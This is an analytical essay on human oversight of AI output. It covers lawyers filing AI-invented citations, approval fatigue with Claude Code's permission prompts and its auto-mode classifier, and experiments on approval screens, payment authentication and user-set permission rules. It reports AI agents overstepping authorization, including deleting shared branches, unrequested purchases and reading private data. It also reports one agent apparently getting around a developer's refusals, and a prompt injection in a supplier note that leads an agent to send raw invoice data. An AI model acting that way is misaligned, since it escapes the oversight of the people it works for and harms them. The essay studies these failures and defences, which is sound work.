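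Suppose US lawyers drafted a million filings with AI and 2% of the drafts, or 20,000, contained an invented citation. If the database's 587 entries were half of the bad filings, 1,174 would have got through and lawyers would have caught 94% of the bad drafts. If the entries were only 5% of the bad filings, 11,740 would have got through and lawyers would have caught 41%.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, reports about one documented case per 41,000 US lawsuits since the start of 2023. But the 41,000 include lawsuits in which nobody used AI, and Clio acknowledges that the count misses errors nobody caught.

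Detection has probably improved as well. Opponents and judges now know what to look for, and Charlotin has automated part of his search. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that lets developers compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million known ones. The nonprofit Free Law Project launched it in 2024. Better detection accounts for an unknown part of the growth in Vaquill AI's count of US entries involving lawyers, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026.

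The worldwide count of these cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the count could be falling because there are fewer errors to catch, even if lawyers are checking no more than before.

Part of the fall may reflect delays in adding decisions to the database. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting Robert's 2026 figures from the new total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, so about a quarter of those were added late. The drop between the second and third quarters was only 14%, and late entries could erase it.

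### Invented cases and unsupported claims

An invented citation is easy to expose, because a search finds either nothing or a different case. A real case that does not support the lawyer's claim is harder to catch, because the link works and the name, court and date are all correct. Hicks notes that Free Law Project's lookup tool shows whether a case exists, but that finding out whether it supports the point takes a careful read. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a search in KeyCite, a commercial service that tells lawyers whether a decision is still good law, won't expose such a case either. A skim may also miss the problem, since the case is often about a related subject.

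*Mata* involved both failures. Castel found that almost none of the real cases in the filing supported the points they were cited for. Confirming that a case existed, as Schwartz did for two of them, could not have revealed this.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 Delaware case, a lawyer responded to a complaint about AI errors by insisting that the authorities were real and supported the argument, according to LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). A correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations, but in the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, the judge objected that the made-up account of the law was still there.

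Errors of this kind may be becoming the most common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, which observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. The database probably undercounts these errors because they are harder to attribute to AI. A judge can prove in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but a misreading of a real case could be the lawyer's own mistake.

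Companies that sell research tools to lawyers try to prevent both failures by having the AI retrieve real legal documents before it answers. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023. Magesh and Surani (2024) ran the first preregistered test of such tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates don't mean that up to a third of the cited cases were fake. The test covered products from 2024, so its results are not a guide to current ones.

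A newer test from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, covers whole briefs instead of answers to questions. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases they cited were real, but opening the links would not reveal a dropped argument, just as it did not reveal the web agent's omissions.

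### Sanctions as a reason to check

Penalties can now be much harsher than a $5,000 fine. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had used AI to draft a brief in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a case much like *Mata*. About two weeks after she filed the brief, the city reported that four of its cases did not exist. The federal court asked her for copies, and she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. She brought three different cases to the hearing and admitted the problem only when the judge questioned her. The judge found that she had also misrepresented seven other cases, and fined her $7,500. The Supreme Court also suspended her for neglecting clients and other misconduct, so the case does not show what penalty four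 fake citations would bring on their own.

In both cases, the opposing side found the invented citations within about two weeks, but few people who use an AI agent have an opponent checking its work.

Sanctions penalize the person who signs a filing for its errors, yet lawyers keep filing invented citations. One possible reason is that the usual penalty is small. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in only 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Suppose a lawyer thinks that a brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case and that someone would notice it half the time. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $30. By the rule for when a check is worth its cost, that justifies six minutes of work at $300 an hour, which is probably not enough to look up 20 citations. But embarrassment, lost clients and the threat to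 a license should make the expected loss much larger, so small fines can't be the whole explanation.

Some lawyers don't think there is anything to check. Schwartz said it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to the legal database Westlaw and checked citations itself. Nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. A fine does little to deter someone who believes the software has already checked. But such ignorance should have become rarer as these cases were publicized, and it can't explain repeat offenses. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised not to cite made-up cases again and then did so at the end of the next sentence.

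Other lawyers leave the checking to a colleague. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and the lawyer in *Leiske* blamed a paralegal's review. The Delaware judge answered that lawyers cannot delegate this duty. That makes the lawyer responsible, but it doesn't stop people from feeling that somebody else has already checked the citations.

Courts also tend to punish lawyers less when they admit their mistakes. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming (Vaquill AI). In August, Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge hearing a case in Delaware, gave a lawyer only a warning, partly because the lawyer understood how serious his mistake was. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct errors quickly, but it also gives them less reason to check before they file, because much of the punishment is for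 covering up.

Another possibility is that sanctions work but the count doesn't show it. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grows fast enough, the number of bad filings can rise even as lawyers catch a larger share of the errors. The Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem had grown despite news stories, training and warnings from judges, but it pointed to Charlotin's count, which can't rule this out. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. A better test would compare similar lawyers who face different penalties and measure how many invented citations they catch before filing.

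## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A developer working with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works directly in a developer's files. For most of its history, it asked for the developer's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic calls these requests permission prompts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent wrote a command that would delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop such a command if they read it closely enough to see which branches it would delete.

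### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it.

As with the invoices, missing a rare error barely changes the approval rate. If a developer refuses 29 harmless commands out of 1,000, perhaps because the agent chose a slow method, her approval rate is about 97% whether she catches the one dangerous command or misses it.

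The March article had put the approval rate at 93%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in about five months. Anthropic does not explain the drop. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the people who refused most often may have switched to other settings.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of the commands. Anthropic reads the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But a plan is also more likely to need changing than a single command is, and a developer may reject one because she prefers a different design, even if she hasn't found an error. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection, users who reviewed both with equal care would reject them at these same rates.

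Users' settings are better evidence that many don't check each command. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

People who turn off prompts may still watch what the agent does. The Decoder describes earlier data from Anthropic in which new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. However, users can interrupt too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

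### A dangerous command in every session

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

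Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as too risky. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The table combines the two results, with some counts calculated from the reported totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
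| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to spot too.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

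### Which conclusions survive

The testers were probably less careful than they would have been on their own projects, because a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) discusses a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If 46% of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command would have refused it on their own machines, the catch rate would be 53% instead of 13.6%, and almost half of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

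Each tester saw only one planted command, which avoided making them suspicious. But the study therefore can't show whether a minority of testers read every prompt or all of them read about one in seven. A company might choose its reviewers more carefully in the first case and show everyone fewer prompts in the second.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which real users refuse prompts, their *d′* would be about 0.8, which is better than chance at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but not by much.

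Repeated prompts may well have reduced the testers' attention, but the study doesn't show how much of the fall from 17% to 5% they caused, because Anthropic did not randomly assign testers to short or long sessions. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be more likely to reach the 50th. The later tasks may also have differed from the earlier ones.

Anthropic was also promoting its own product, since the same article announced that the classifier would replace most prompts by default, in a setting called auto mode. The company describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous but does not list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the choice of commands favored the classifier.

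Real mistakes may be harder to spot because they often look like reasonable attempts to finish the job. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees had authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them at the time, so a person may have caught some of the actions the classifier missed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

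Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

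The tester study gives good reason to doubt that a permission prompt alone will stop a dangerous command. The classifier caught far more of the study's dangerous commands than people clicking through a series of prompts did. The study does not establish how often developers would catch such commands while working on their own code, or that the classifier is better than someone who reads every command carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person.

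### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is declining attention to a prompt after many similar ones. Researchers studied it in security warnings long before coding agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment with 102 students who installed apps on their own phones. Before each installation, an app store built by the researchers showed which permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on which four these were.

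At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, this fell to 55% by the end, even though they knew what to refuse and saw only about five warnings per weekday. Among those randomly assigned to warnings that kept changing in appearance, it fell only to 76%. The difference suggests that repeating the same warning was part of the problem, since any learning that nothing bad happened after accepting should have affected everyone equally. Vance and colleagues also found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

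Habituation within a session could explain why Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but not why 83% of them approved the dangerous command early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts from their own work, or seen no reason to care about a test environment.

People do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in 2013. Firefox users clicked through only 7% of warnings that a site might install harmful software. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity. The harmful-software warnings were nearly always right, while the identity warnings often appeared because a legitimate site was set up badly.

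Chrome's identity warnings also followed the pattern expected from habituation. The most common type made up 56% of these warnings. People clicked through it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through a rarer type, for expired security certificates, 57% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. This comparison is not experimental, and people may have had good reasons to treat the two types differently. Users opened the explanation behind an identity warning only 1.6% of the time, and people also seldom open the source links in AI answers.

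Like the identity warnings, a permission prompt before every command nearly always interrupts something harmless. Fatigue may also affect people who review larger pieces of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Over roughly the same months, reviewers on the same projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general.

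Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers should have approved more and found less to comment on. The researchers note that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, but this would happen with either habituation or better code, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve.

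### Why developers stop reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

In the interviews, one developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another stopped caring after a series of similar requests, and a third often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

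These are volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and people may overstate how careful they are. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tested another way of granting permissions, three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose a developer takes ten seconds to read one, her time costs $90 an hour, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading catches half of the dangerous ones. Each reading then costs 25 cents, so it is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would do more than $500 of damage. Damage to a company's customer database would easily exceed that, but damage to a scratch folder that she can restore in a minute would not. Many developers say they make this distinction, including the 76.6% of Salerno's respondents who reported looking more closely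 at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell what a command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including some in which an agent wiped a drive or leaked passwords. They counted problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file may contain any code. The developer sees only the file's name, so she would have to open it to check it properly.

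*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. The finance employee could at least compare the invoice with the linked cleaning contractor's agreement. A developer who sees only a command has to work out its effects from her own knowledge or look elsewhere.

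The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report disasters they prevented. User review was not the most common cause. Zhong and colleagues blamed the AI model in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, and counted many reports under more than one cause.

A developer who refuses a request may not know whether the agent complied. Salerno's team interviewed one developer who refused several requests from a coding agent, after which it stopped asking and continued the task. The developer believed that it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had instead switched to an acceptable method.

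### Automated review or fewer decisions

One response to this evidence is to let software, rather than the user, review actions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In auto mode, actions such as reading a file go ahead without review, and a classifier examines riskier ones. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts.

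The main argument for automated review is that fatigue doesn't affect the classifier. It also restores some protection for people who had already turned off their prompts and would otherwise have no review.

But the classifier has to infer what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user could settle whether they consented, provided they read the question.

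The other response is to keep people involved but ask them for fewer and larger decisions. A classifier can help with this too. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Suppose it also catches 89% of dangerous commands, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 commands, it would then flag about 89 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones. About 18% of the commands a person reviewed would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% if they reviewed every command. The browser data suggest that people pay more attention to warnings that are usually right, though 18% is still far below the accuracy of Firefox's warnings about harmful software.

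Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end of the task. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The system interrupts the user only when the agent requests access to something sensitive, because nobody can undo a password leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 11 other tasks with hidden side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the changes in the other three for the user to review.

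However, people may still approve a harmful change that is held for their review. In Grunde-McLaughlin's last study of web agents, people reviewing finished work caught only 54% of the wrong answers, although they spent several minutes on each. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step either, because Anthropic didn't plant any to test this.

Anthropic's advice combines the two responses. Even with auto mode as the default, the company recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. That leaves people with fewer decisions and a stronger reason to read each one. The tester study can't show how well people would review these actions, because its testers faced a stream of prompts and had nothing of their own at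 stake.

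## Experiments on the design of approval screens and rules

A company that keeps approval prompts can change what they show or how often they appear. Two experiments tested these changes separately. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared four versions of an approval screen. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared having people approve every action with automated review and with rules people set in advance.

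### An approved recipient and a forbidden file

In Hossain's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. But sending the file would break the user's instruction, because it contains the raw rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

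Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a person can recognize it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

The simplest of the four screens showed a short description of the action. The second showed the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the steps that mattered and showed their combined consequence above the buttons. In the invoice example, the reviewer was told that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the instruction.

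Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one screen to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The last row of the table is *d′*, calculated from the first two rows.

| | Short prompt | Exact details | Full log | Combined consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Benign requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
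| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| *d′* | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

People were better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones with the combined screen than with the short prompt, but they also refused more readily. They caught 76% of the unsafe requests instead of 45%, while their refusals of benign requests rose from 8% to 14%. If they had still refused only 8% of benign requests, the combined screen's *d′* of 1.8 implies that they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe ones. So roughly two thirds of the improvement came from better judgment and the rest from refusing more often.

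### More information and better organization

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from providing more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short prompt. Organizing the same facts around their consequence lowered it by a further 8.3 points.

That last step is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. On average, people approved 1.95 of their six unsafe requests with the log and 1.45 with the combined screen. A few unusually careless people in one group could produce that half-request difference, so Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios. They estimated that the combined screen led to 7.9 fewer unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is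 about a 90% chance that the combined screen helped at all.

Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the gain from information. If its uncertainty is similar, the true gain is probably between 10 and 35 points. They did not register their analysis in advance, and they do not say whether they randomly assigned people to the screens.

The full log added both the user's instruction and the history of the agent's steps. No participant saw the instruction without the history, so it is unclear how much a one-line reminder of the instruction would have helped. The instructions also came from a prepared scenario, not from the participants themselves. Someone who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes ago may not need the reminder, so the log may add less in real use.

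People need the history to recognize cumulative violations, but one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps. When a violation depended on links between several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the combined screen. In workflows of 12 steps, they approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the combined screen and 20 of 60 with the log. These groups overlap and are too small to show where the combined screen works best.

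People's confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the combined screen. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the combined screen, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is still more encouraging than the false confidence Grunde-McLaughlin found with a redesigned agent trace.

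### Whether people checked the statement

The combined consequence came with links to the steps that supported it, but Hossain and colleagues do not report how often people opened them. Every statement in the experiment was correct, so someone who believed the statements without checking did as well as someone who checked. The authors acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could produce automation bias, and they propose testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

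In a real product, software would have to write the statement. Hossain's team built a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files the agent used to make each new file. In a separate test without human participants, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts on 120 benign actions. It caught 95% of local violations but only 86% of cumulative ones, which people also find hard to see. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer gets no statement about it and may take the lack of one as a good sign.

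A file's history may also not show whether the file contains raw invoice rows or only totals. The agent has to read the raw rows to calculate the totals, so the file would come from those rows in either case. A reviewer who is told that report.csv came from raw invoice rows may still need to open it.

The monitor can block actions itself instead of informing a person. With blocking turned on, one agent carried out unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 benign tasks. Both agents used small language models, and the test attacks came from only 24 templates. When the monitor's records were incomplete, its catch rate for cumulative violations fell to 64%.

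An approval screen can also rate the danger of a request. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested this with cryptocurrency wallets, which ask the owner to sign a request before a website can move their money. The usual request is a block of technical data. The new version added a plain-language summary and a color showing the level of risk. The share of people who signed a request for unlimited access to their funds fell from 36.5% to 9.8%. People also signed safe requests more often. For example, 86.3% signed an ordinary login request with the new version, compared with 61.5% with the usual one.

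These improvements are larger than Hossain's, but people could have achieved them by following the colors. In their comments, about four times as many people mentioned the risk labels and colors as mentioned the summaries. Hossain's team left out such risk ratings because they would have added extra information to its screen. Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

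### Dynamic linking in payments

European payment law already requires something close to Hossain's exact-details screen. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this requirement dynamic linking. When a payment needs strong customer authentication (two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone), the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid.

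Suppose the finance employee is paying the cleaning contractor, and her bank texts her the amount (€18,400), the contractor's account and a code. If malicious software changes the account after she approves, the code no longer works. The Bundesbank's *Frequently asked questions concerning security and privacy* contrasts this with the printed lists of codes that some banks used before September 2019. Any code on such a list could authorize any payment, so approving one payment could authorize a different one.

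Dynamic linking ensures that the bank carries out the payment she approved, even if that payment is wrong. The €18,400 and the contractor's name match her approval, but finding the error requires checking a contract that the bank has never seen. Hossain's exact-details screen has the same weakness, because report.csv and the auditor's address are accurate. With a combined statement, she might also see that the payment is €3,600 more than the fee in the signed contract.

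The protection is also looser for batches. If she approves 50 invoices together, the regulation ties the code to the total and the list of payees but, as written, not to the amount each payee receives. This means €3,600 could move from one supplier on the list to another without changing the total or the list. A batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), and nobody could compare them all by eye.

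### Whether payers read the details

The rule can catch a changed payment only if the payer reads the message. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied this with a simulated bank attack in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). Participants received a text message with a code and the payment details, which sometimes showed a different account number from the one they had intended to pay. In *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010), Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang report that 21% failed to notice when half of the digits had changed, and that 61% of the attacks succeeded when only one of the eight digits was different.

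These people had the right information in front of them and had to look at the message to copy the code, but many still did not compare the numbers closely enough. International account numbers are much longer, so they are probably harder to compare.

*Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (Haupert, 2019) later found similar problems among German bank customers. It concluded that people often didn't know which steps mattered for security, so they checked the payment details badly or not at all. Haupert partly blamed banks for giving customers misleading information, and noted that the EU rules do not cover this weakness.

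People may also believe they have checked when they haven't. In *A Usability Evaluation of Money Transfer Apps in the United States* (2023), Nakaizumi, Patel and colleagues watched ten people send money in copies of popular apps. The participants said they had confirmed the details, but several paid the wrong person when two recipients had similar names. The researchers then put all the details on one confirmation page and added a warning about similar names. People liked the new design but still made mistakes. With five people per version, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

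Software can take over the comparison that people do badly. Since October 9, 2025, payment providers across Europe have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and tell the payer the result before the payment is made. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped to prevent an incorrect transfer. That second figure is self-reported, and Latvijas Banka, the country's central bank, provides one of the verification services. The check also finds only mismatched names, so it would not catch an overpayment to the right contractor.

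How easily people can stop once they have doubts also matters. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) had about 9,000 UK adults handle three payments in a simulated banking app. One was fraudulent, such as a fake invoice for a new kitchen, and participants had an incentive to avoid it while making the two legitimate payments. Warnings that stressed the possible loss reduced the share who paid the fraudster by 18%. A design that warned people only about risky payments and also offered prominent buttons to cancel or postpone reduced that share by 81%.

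When the fraud came third, the warnings about loss no longer made a significant difference, while the effect of the extra buttons grew. This suggests some people had doubts but needed an easy way to act on them. An approval prompt with a "hold and ask" button might help the finance employee in the same way. But a third of the payments were fraudulent and the app's risk warnings were often perfectly accurate, and few products could match either condition.

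### Rules set in advance

The same payment regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication for payments to recipients on a trusted list, and for later payments in a series with the same payee and amount. Setting up the list or the series still requires strong authentication. These exemptions work like standing permission rules, in which a person decides once how to treat future actions.

If the contractor is on the trusted list, the €18,400 invoice can be paid without a new authentication. The exemption for recurring payments is narrower. If the company has set up a recurring payment of €14,800, that exemption would remove the routine prompts but still produce one for €18,400, because the amount has changed.

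Yan tested much broader rules on 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of travel. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

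One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and sending ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could allow such actions automatically, be asked each time, or never allow them. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

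| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules reduced the number of prompts, but after adjustment they blocked 20.1 points less overreach than approving every action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, though this difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time rules saved compared with approving every action could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over many days, because people set the rules only once.

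The protection was weak mainly because people approved overreaching actions when asked, not because they had carelessly allowed them in advance. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, the user had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

It is less clear why people who had set rules approved so much more. The overall result also counts actions that strict rules blocked, so it can't be explained by the strictest people seeing fewer prompts and leaving a more permissive group to answer the rest. Yan did not ask people for their reasons, but perhaps they felt that their rules had already protected them, or took a prompt as a sign that the action fell within those rules.

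The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan assigned the first participants at random, but the 94 with usable data were split into groups of 34, 44 and 16, and the group of 16 was the one that set rules. If all three designs were equally likely, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. More people may have given up when they had to set rules, and those who stayed may have differed from the people in the other groups. Yan later recruited more people for the rules condition alone. The result was similar when these later recruits were left out, but that does not rule out a difference in who finished.

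Approving overreach is not always a mistake, either. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Someone can also read the $12 insurance offer carefully and decide to buy it. Yan's blocking rate therefore measures how well people kept the assistant to its original task, which is not quite the same as how often they caught errors.

Some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the task, participants had judged examples of similar actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts about overreach matched an example the person had answered with "never", and people approved 24 of these prompts. They may have had good reasons to change their minds in those cases, but a firm rule would have held them to their earlier answer.

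Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", and 36 of the 70 actions in the category went ahead. If everyone had chosen it, the rules group would have blocked 54% of all overreach, about the same as automated review, instead of 40%. But participants could not know when they set the rule that both actions would be overreach, and the other three categories mixed necessary actions with overreach. For example, "never spend money" would have stopped the insurance but also the airport ride.

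Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient or the amount, as in the exemption for a recurring series of payments. The interface could also show people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them. Participants reported high control with all three designs, so their ratings would not have shown that the rules blocked less.

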